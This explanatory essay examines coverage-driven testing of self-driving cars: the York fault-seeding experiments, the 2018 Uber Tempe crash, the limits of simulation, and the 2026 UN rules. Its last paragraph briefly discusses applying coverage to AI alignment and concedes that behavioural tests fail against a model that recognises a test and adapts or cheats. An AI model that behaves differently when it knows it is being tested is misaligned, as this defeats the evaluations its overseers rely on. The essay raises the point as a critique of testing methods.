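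Some companies use the language through Foretellix's product, Foretify. Torc, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, says its developers use Foretify with a ready-made package of highway scenarios and test plans. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, describes Mazda using Foretify and its coverage maps. Foretellix also lists Volvo, Woven by Toyota and Nuro as customers. Volvo, NVIDIA and a Toyota investment fund are investors in Foretellix, so not all of these endorsements are independent. Foretellix (2025) announced that it was connecting its tools to NVIDIA's DRIVE AV platform, and Foretellix (2026) announced in June that it was connecting them to NVIDIA's Alpamayo.

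So developers find the method useful enough to pay for, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison showing that it finds faults other methods miss.

### The York experiments

Researchers at the University of York ran such a comparison twice, using "situation coverage", which is close to Hollander's idea. They put known faults into simulated cars to see which tests exposed them.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, built a simple world of straight roads, junctions, parked cars and moving cars, in which the AV had to navigate to a target. They measured three distances, such as the one from the AV's start to the target, and split each into six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 buckets. The program generated 20,000 random maps but simulated only those that filled an empty bucket. For comparison, a purely random tester ran for the same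 computing time and simulated every map it generated. Each simulated map ran seven times, with a different fault each time, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times.

The coverage method filled about 80% of the buckets, and random testing filled 36%. Both found all seven faults. The coverage method exposed slightly more faults per map, averaging 5.05 against 4.50. But random testing completed 218 maps in the same time, against about 170, so it exposed faults more often in total (about 980 times against 860). Higher coverage was also only weakly related to the share of runs in which a fault appeared.

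Hawkins and Alexander had hoped for more, and they looked for reasons. They had chosen faults that were easy to trigger, because the car's own software was so immature that about a third of its runs had an accident even without an added fault. Random testing is good at finding such faults. They expect coverage to help more with mature, complex software, where the remaining faults may need several conditions at once. Their expectation is plausible and resembles Hollander's reason for moving to the rare 5% of driving once a car can handle the rest, but their experiment didn't test it.

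The choice of buckets may matter as much. The coverage method's biggest advantage was with two faults that appeared only during overtaking, yet none of the three distances described overtaking. On the method's maps, the car tended to take longer trips, so it probably had more cars to overtake. Buckets based on overtaking itself might have worked better.

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the more realistic CARLA simulator. Their AV met one other car at a T-junction, in 12 possible arrangements and under varying weather and road friction, and relied on a camera to decide when to brake. The coverage method favoured values that it had used least so far. Each method had 100 runs without an added fault and 100 with each of three faults:

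| Fault | Crashes, random | Crashes, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 | 30 |
| AV brakes only if 95% sure it sees a car | 69 | 58 |
| AV ignores cars away from the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| AV ignores cars until they are extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Excluding the 30 crashes that happened even without the faults, random testing triggered the faults 39, 24 and 10 times, and coverage-based testing triggered them 28, 21 and 7 times. Tahir and Alexander consider the two methods about equal at revealing faults, which is fair because even the largest difference could be due to chance in 100 runs.

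They instead see the benefit of coverage in spreading runs more evenly across junction arrangements, which makes the arrangements easier to compare. Random testing tried some of them so rarely that it produced failure rates of 100% from very little evidence. Still, 100 runs over 12 arrangements is only about eight each, and four crashes in eight runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

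The method also balanced each parameter separately, not in combination with the others. With eight environmental parameters of six levels each, the full space had 12 × 6^8, or about 20 million, combinations. If a fault required fog, a wet road and one particular arrangement, this kind of coverage didn't ensure that the three were tested together.

Later work gives steered testing some support. *LawBreaker* (2022) describes a search for traffic-law violations by Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In four repeats of 420 tests each, the search outperformed random generation on two versions of Apollo. But its goal was to find violations, whereas the York methods were meant to spread tests over all situations. Hollander's 2016 post includes both aims, and he uses the term "criticality coverage" for a measure of how close tests get to danger. This measure has no 100%, so it can guide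 a search but can't show how much remains untested.

Combination coverage has also exposed real problems in Apollo. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used it to generate varied scenarios for version 6 and found that the software sometimes couldn't make a simple right turn. The tool won first place in a testing competition with more than 110 entrants. This is a good result for coverage, and the software was more mature than York's, but without seeded faults we can't tell how many problems the tests missed.

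Small details can greatly affect a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which repeats an earlier comparison of guided and random testing, reports that the original code had an undocumented setting that changed how it detected collisions. The guided method and the random baseline needed different values for this setting.

### Why a coverage grade isn't a measure of risk

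The most serious objection to coverage is that the grade depends on who chose the buckets. If a plan has no bucket for stopped school buses, the AV can get a grade of 1 without meeting one. A company can also improve its grade without running another test by merging buckets. In Hollander's overtaking example, if it merges the speeds from 60 to 80 km/h into one bucket, runs at 65 km/h on the right may close the gap. ASAM's language makes such changes easy, because a user can override the targets in a shared plan or disable an item. This flexibility is useful because a truck company doesn't need every test a city taxi needs, but anyone judging the grade has to see the plan as well.

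Regulators may soon have to make that judgment. A proposed framework for approving automated driving systems requires test scenarios to cover the ODD adequately, according to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024). Even people in the industry are unsure what counts as adequate. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries. They found that companies use scenario coverage alongside collisions, fault rates and other measures, but still struggle to tell whether their evidence is comprehensive enough. Nine people, most of them existing contacts of the researchers, can't represent the whole industry, but they describe the difficulty that the objection predicts.

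*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that simple, relevant coverage criteria of the kind used for software and hardware can't be defined for AVs. This is correct in the sense that no agreed list exists whose completion would show that an AV is safe, but testers can still count useful things, such as right-hand overtakes, and learn something even from a count of zero. The same work also rejects simulated miles as sufficient evidence and says that testers also need proof that the simulation includes the many different roads, traffic conditions and kinds of weather, which is close to Hollander's own demand.

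Hollander concedes much of this and holds that verification is never finished. He points out that tests can execute every line of a program even if somebody forgot to write half of its functions. In his 2019 post he calls producing a single figure for residual risk, such as miles per accident, "a very hard thing to do", and explains that coverage and performance grades are instead meant for the daily work of testing.

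The formula that RAND used for miles shows how far apart the two are. Suppose that a bucket has 50 runs, drawn at random from the situations it covers, and the AV passes them all. With 95% confidence, its failure rate in that bucket is below

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

Even if a vehicle passes every run in a full bucket, it could still fail in about one of every 18 such encounters. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 clean runs in that bucket. This is practical in simulation for the buckets that worry them most, but not for all 9,765,625 combinations in the earlier example, which would take about 29 billion runs. To turn the failure rates into crashes per mile, the testers would also have to find out how often each situation occurs on real roads.

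## Finding dangers nobody listed, in simulation and on the road

The plan behind a coverage grade may omit the worst dangers because nobody has thought of them. Engineers call these unknown unknowns. In a 2016 post on the Foretellix blog, Hollander admitted that tsunamis weren't on his list of AV hazards until he read a post by Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars. Templeton had discussed a clip of a driver in Japan turning his car around in front of an oncoming tsunami with less than a second to spare.

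Templeton was fairly relaxed about this. He said developers put every crazy situation they can think of into their simulators, and somebody will add a tsunami now that the clip is famous. Hollander agreed, but he expected that even when AVs are 100 times safer than people, they will still have some crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

### Expected and unexpected bugs

At a 2017 symposium in Stuttgart, Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center proposed simulating a cut-in many times, choosing speeds and distances as often as they occur in real traffic. Hollander asked why Hungar didn't favour extreme values, which find more bugs. Hungar replied that he had regulators in mind, who want to know how severe and how probable the known problems are and assume that manufacturers will find the rest.

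In Foretellix's *What's new in AV verification* (2017), Hollander calls these known problems expected bugs. Suppose an AV stops too late for a cyclist because its camera is weak, its software is slow to combine the sensor data and its brakes are mediocre. The engineers knew each of these could happen, so they can search the range of speeds and distances for combinations at which the AV fails. Now suppose it stops too late only if the cyclist appears in the first few seconds after a human driver hands over control, or while the car is receiving an urgent message from another vehicle. Hollander calls that an unexpected bug, because nobody suspected that the handover or the message could affect how the AV responds to a cyclist.

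Hollander argues that Monte Carlo simulation assumes the engineers already know what can go wrong, whereas CDV helps them find out. This is true only up to a point, because a random generator can combine only the elements somebody has included. It can put a cyclist in the road just after a handover without anybody requesting that pair, but it cannot produce a tsunami from rain, cyclists and lane changes.

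### When the requirements are wrong

A test can also include a dangerous situation without detecting the danger. In his 2025 talk, Hollander described a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. He calls this a spec bug, meaning that the stated requirements fail to capture what people want. If the only automatic checks were for collisions and traffic violations, the robot could pass every simulation of that scene.

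Foretellix's *It's the spec bugs that kill you* (2015) gives a much worse example. An American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS device, noticed that the battery was low and changed it. When the device restarted, it replaced the coordinates with its own position. The soldier pressed "Fire", and the strike killed him and three comrades. Hollander thinks the programmer probably wrote what the specification required and tested it successfully, though he says he knows nothing more about the device. He also claims, based on examples rather than a count, that most bugs that kill people are of this kind.

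### Widening the list

One of Hollander's remedies is a growing catalogue of scenarios, ideally shared by the whole industry. Manufacturers would run it on every software release, and regulators would use a representative part of it. People would invent most of the scenarios, and software would extract others from recorded driving. He expected recordings to supply many scenarios, but probably not very rare ones such as a tsunami. If a crash revealed a situation that one company hadn't anticipated, every company could then test for it. This is valuable, but it identifies the danger only after a crash.

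He also wants the generator to mix many kinds of risk in one run, such as bad weather, odd roads, reckless drivers, broken cameras and passengers who demand an emergency stop. His example is a 2023 collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine that was driving on the wrong side of the road and running a red light. Few engineers would have written a test combining those conditions, even though none of them is exotic.

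An example with invented numbers shows what mixing can do. Suppose that one in 20 of the other vehicles in a simulation is an emergency vehicle, one in 20 drives on the wrong side and one in 20 runs the light, all independently. The combination occurs once in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 runs, so 100,000 runs would include about a dozen cases. But if the crash also requires a wet road and a parked van blocking the view, each with the same probability, the combination occurs once in 3.2 million runs, and testers would probably miss it in 100,000. If the simulation's designers made every emergency vehicle obey the traffic lights, the combination would never occur, however many runs the testers did.

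Automatic checkers flag warning signs such as near misses. Search software can then vary the runs that came closest to an accident, which can improve the odds of finding unlisted dangers. At the Stuttgart symposium, John Redford of the British company Five AI similarly proposed recording the AV software's estimates of its surroundings. Testers could compare whether a person was there with whether the vision system reported one, and with what certainty. A run in which the system stops detecting a pedestrian is worth studying even if the car doesn't hit her.

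When the testers find a bug, Hollander wants them to look for related ones. A tsunami, for example, should make them think of mudslides. He borrows the idea of generic hazard patterns from the software researcher Michael Jackson. These are ways that many systems go wrong, such as when they start up, change mode or mistake one thing for another. In a hospital, mistaken identity could mean the wrong patient or the wrong drug. The GPS device failed when starting up, and the imagined cyclist bug follows a change of mode, so a tester who knew the patterns would have had a reason to try both.

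Foretellix also sells software for this purpose. Its *Finding the Unknown Unknowns* describes a Tesla that hit a stationary truck on a Taiwanese highway, and says the software can generate hundreds of thousands of variations with the truck in other positions, lanes and colours. Generating these variations is a sensible response to a crash, but they start from a danger that had already been in the news, so the example doesn't show that the software finds unknown ones.

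Hollander wants teams to test at the edge of the ODD and to repeat their tests whenever the ODD changes. For example, a car may work in both Britain and France but fail when it has to switch sides of the road. He says such cases are obvious once someone has discovered them.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The crash prompted a post about deploying AVs that Hollander wrote for the Foretellix blog that year, before the cause was public. He suggested that the software might have failed to recognise a person in dark clothes walking a bicycle loaded with bags, though he also mentioned a rumour that Uber had switched off the lidar, the car's laser sensor. If the software had failed in that way, he expected a system that constantly mixed scenarios to find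 the bug "with good probability", even if nobody had thought of that exact combination.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that the lidar had been working and that the car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and settled on a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

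The software did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second and rely on the safety driver, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

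So Hollander was right to suspect misclassification, but the investigators didn't blame dark clothes or bags. The more serious fault was that the software discarded her earlier positions. Uber later fixed this.

The software also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. This danger was already known. Uber's safety drivers reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally, and the company trained them for it. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Nine months before the crash, Hollander had quoted a list of hazards from a PhD thesis that included "jaywalk", and he called everything on it a classic expected bug. A scenario generator that used a shared catalogue would therefore almost certainly have included a person crossing away from a crosswalk, but one that Uber's engineers had built from their own software's assumptions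 might not have.

Even then, the simulated car might have passed. Many simulations skip the sensors and give the planning software the correct label for every object. Uber's software could predict that somebody would cross if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, so with perfect labels it might have braked in time. The testers would have had to simulate the changing labels too. A record like Redford's would then have been useful, because an object that keeps changing between a vehicle and something unknown is suspicious well before anyone is hurt.

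Hollander's claim is plausible for this crash if the simulation included unreliable perception. But the NTSB also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. The company already knew about jaywalkers from its drivers, and a failed simulation would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Two later tests recreated the crash. Uber simulated it with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. On a closed course, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard Volvo of the same model towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in its test cars, either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of the impact. Uber could change its simulation easily, but the result depended on how accurately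 it modelled the scene. Thatcham's test used a real car and sensors but could reproduce only a few versions of the event.

### From software to the street

Hollander makes the same trade-off in Foretellix's *The “Synthetic Sensor Input” problem in AV verification* (2017), where he lists six execution platforms, the settings in which a test can run:

| Platform | What it uses | What it adds, and its limits |
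|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | A high-level model of the AV | Finds mistakes in the concept before anyone writes the software |
| Software in the loop | The AV's actual software | Finds most bugs, but testers have to simulate the sensors |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some of the car's electronics | Can include real sensors, and has to run in real time |
| Stationary vehicle | A whole car with its wheels spinning in place | Tests the complete car on projected images |
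| Automated test track | A moving car, other cars and dummies | Uses real objects, but control is imprecise and the choice of objects is small |
| Street driving | The car in ordinary traffic | Completely real, but testers can't choose what happens |

Platforms further down the table are generally more accurate, but also more expensive and harder to control and debug. Hollander therefore puts most tests in software. He reported that by 2017 nearly everyone at the Stuttgart symposium accepted simulation as the way to find most bugs. He also cited Waymo's chief executive at the time, who said the company learned more from about a billion simulated miles a year than from its street driving.

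Ideally, the engineers write each scenario once and use it on every platform. For each platform, the testing system works out whether the scenario can run in full, with only some of its parameter values, or not at all. For example, a simulation of a person crossing the road can vary the person's height, clothing and speed, as well as the weather. A test track can pull a dummy across at a few speeds, in whatever weather there is that day. Nobody can stage the crossing on the street, but software can search the recordings for times when it happened. The system adds all the runs to the same verification plan, so the team can see which situations it has tested on any platform.

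The combined count still has to show where each run took place, because 50 simulated crossings are weaker evidence than 49 simulated crossings and a track test that agrees with them. Testers can also check the simulator by running the same scenario in simulation and with a real car. If the real car consistently brakes half a second later than the simulated one, they should doubt the other simulated results too.

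### Can anyone trust the simulated world?

A simulator may be wrong. It can easily place cars and pedestrians, but the AV also needs realistic camera images, lidar points and radar echoes that match each other. Hollander wrote in the 2017 post that nobody knew how to produce these well, and he called the problem "a real pain".

He listed several ways around it, none of them satisfactory:

- An "object shortcut" leaves out the sensors and gives the planning software a list of objects, with some random error added. It tests the planning but skips the parts that engineers often worry about most.
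- Recorded sensor data is realistic, but if the recorded car turned left and the AV decides to turn right, the recording is useless from then on. Ordinary drives also contain few dangerous moments.
- A three-dimensional model of a real city lets testers stage new events there. Its radar reflections were too crude in 2017 for testing the sensors themselves.

A reader asked why engineers couldn't test the sensors and the planning separately. Hollander answered that people did, but most of those he had talked to thought separate testing wasn't nearly good enough. A vision system recognises a car correctly only some of the time, and they worried that its errors might interact with a changing situation and cause a bug. He gave this answer 14 months before the Uber crash, in which such errors interacted with the planning software in this way.

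People are difficult to simulate too. The NTSB noted that the woman in Tempe took no evasive action, although the approaching car would have been visible to her. A simulation in which pedestrians always step back from oncoming cars would never have produced that crash. But making every simulated pedestrian reckless would waste engineers' time on collisions that no driver could avoid.

The problem remained in 2025, when Hollander said in his talk that making rare situations realistic was crucial but hard, because there are few real examples to copy. He hoped that AI models that generate whole scenes would help. That is reasonable, but a convincing picture of a rare event may still be wrong in some detail that matters to a sensor, and the shortage of real examples makes such errors difficult to detect.

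### What the UN rules require

Regulators have settled on a similar mixture of tests. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A UN official said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that the European Union, the United States, China, Japan, Britain and Canada have endorsed them.

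Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal. They also have to monitor their vehicles after release and write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits unlisted dangers because a fixed set of tests would cover only the listed ones, and monitoring can reveal some of the others. But officials have to judge whether a company has looked hard enough for them.

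They also have to judge its simulators. The draft rules required manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests were credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposed amendment in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document what each simulator covers and its limits. The European Commission and Britain have proposed letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules, based on the new regulation. But GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the idea did not settle how to grade a simulator's credibility or what safety margin to allow for its errors.

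### Cars with almost no specification

A growing number of developers train one AI system to do nearly the whole job, from sensor data to steering and braking. Hollander argued in 2025 that this approach, called end-to-end driving, makes spec bugs worse. Such a project effectively starts with the instruction to imitate good human drivers "but drive even safer". Engineers add scenarios and checks as they find problems, and these gradually become the specification. There are hardly any separate components to test, so testers mostly have to judge the whole car by its behavior.

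The object shortcut also becomes much less useful, because there is no longer a clean point for handing over a list of objects. Foretellix uses this in its marketing to present realistic sensor simulation as necessary for systems like Tesla's and Wayve's.

Learned driving might avoid some spec bugs, though. Uber's system didn't account for jaywalking because its engineers hadn't explicitly programmed the possibility. A system trained on human driving could learn to slow down for people in the road without anybody writing that rule. But nobody could look up the rule to check it, and the training data would contain very few examples of rare dangers such as tsunamis.

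Hollander has since applied the same ideas to general AI models. In Foretellix's *The V&V method*, he proposed that a very capable AI should build and verify a limited machine for each complex task instead of doing the task itself. This works only if the AI reliably follows the process and accepts human vetoes. His *Coverage driven alignment* (2026) suggests using a coverage map to train and test whether a model behaves as people intend. One bucket in the map might combine the temptation of profit with the role of an AI chief executive. He describes this as reasoning by analogy, "not a result". He admits that the method suits a mostly well-behaved model better than one that cheats, because failure rates mean little when an adversary can seek out the worst case. When a reader pressed him on this in a comment under *When is misalignment just a bug?*, he agreed that testing behaviour isn't enough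 against a model that can recognise a test and adapt to it.
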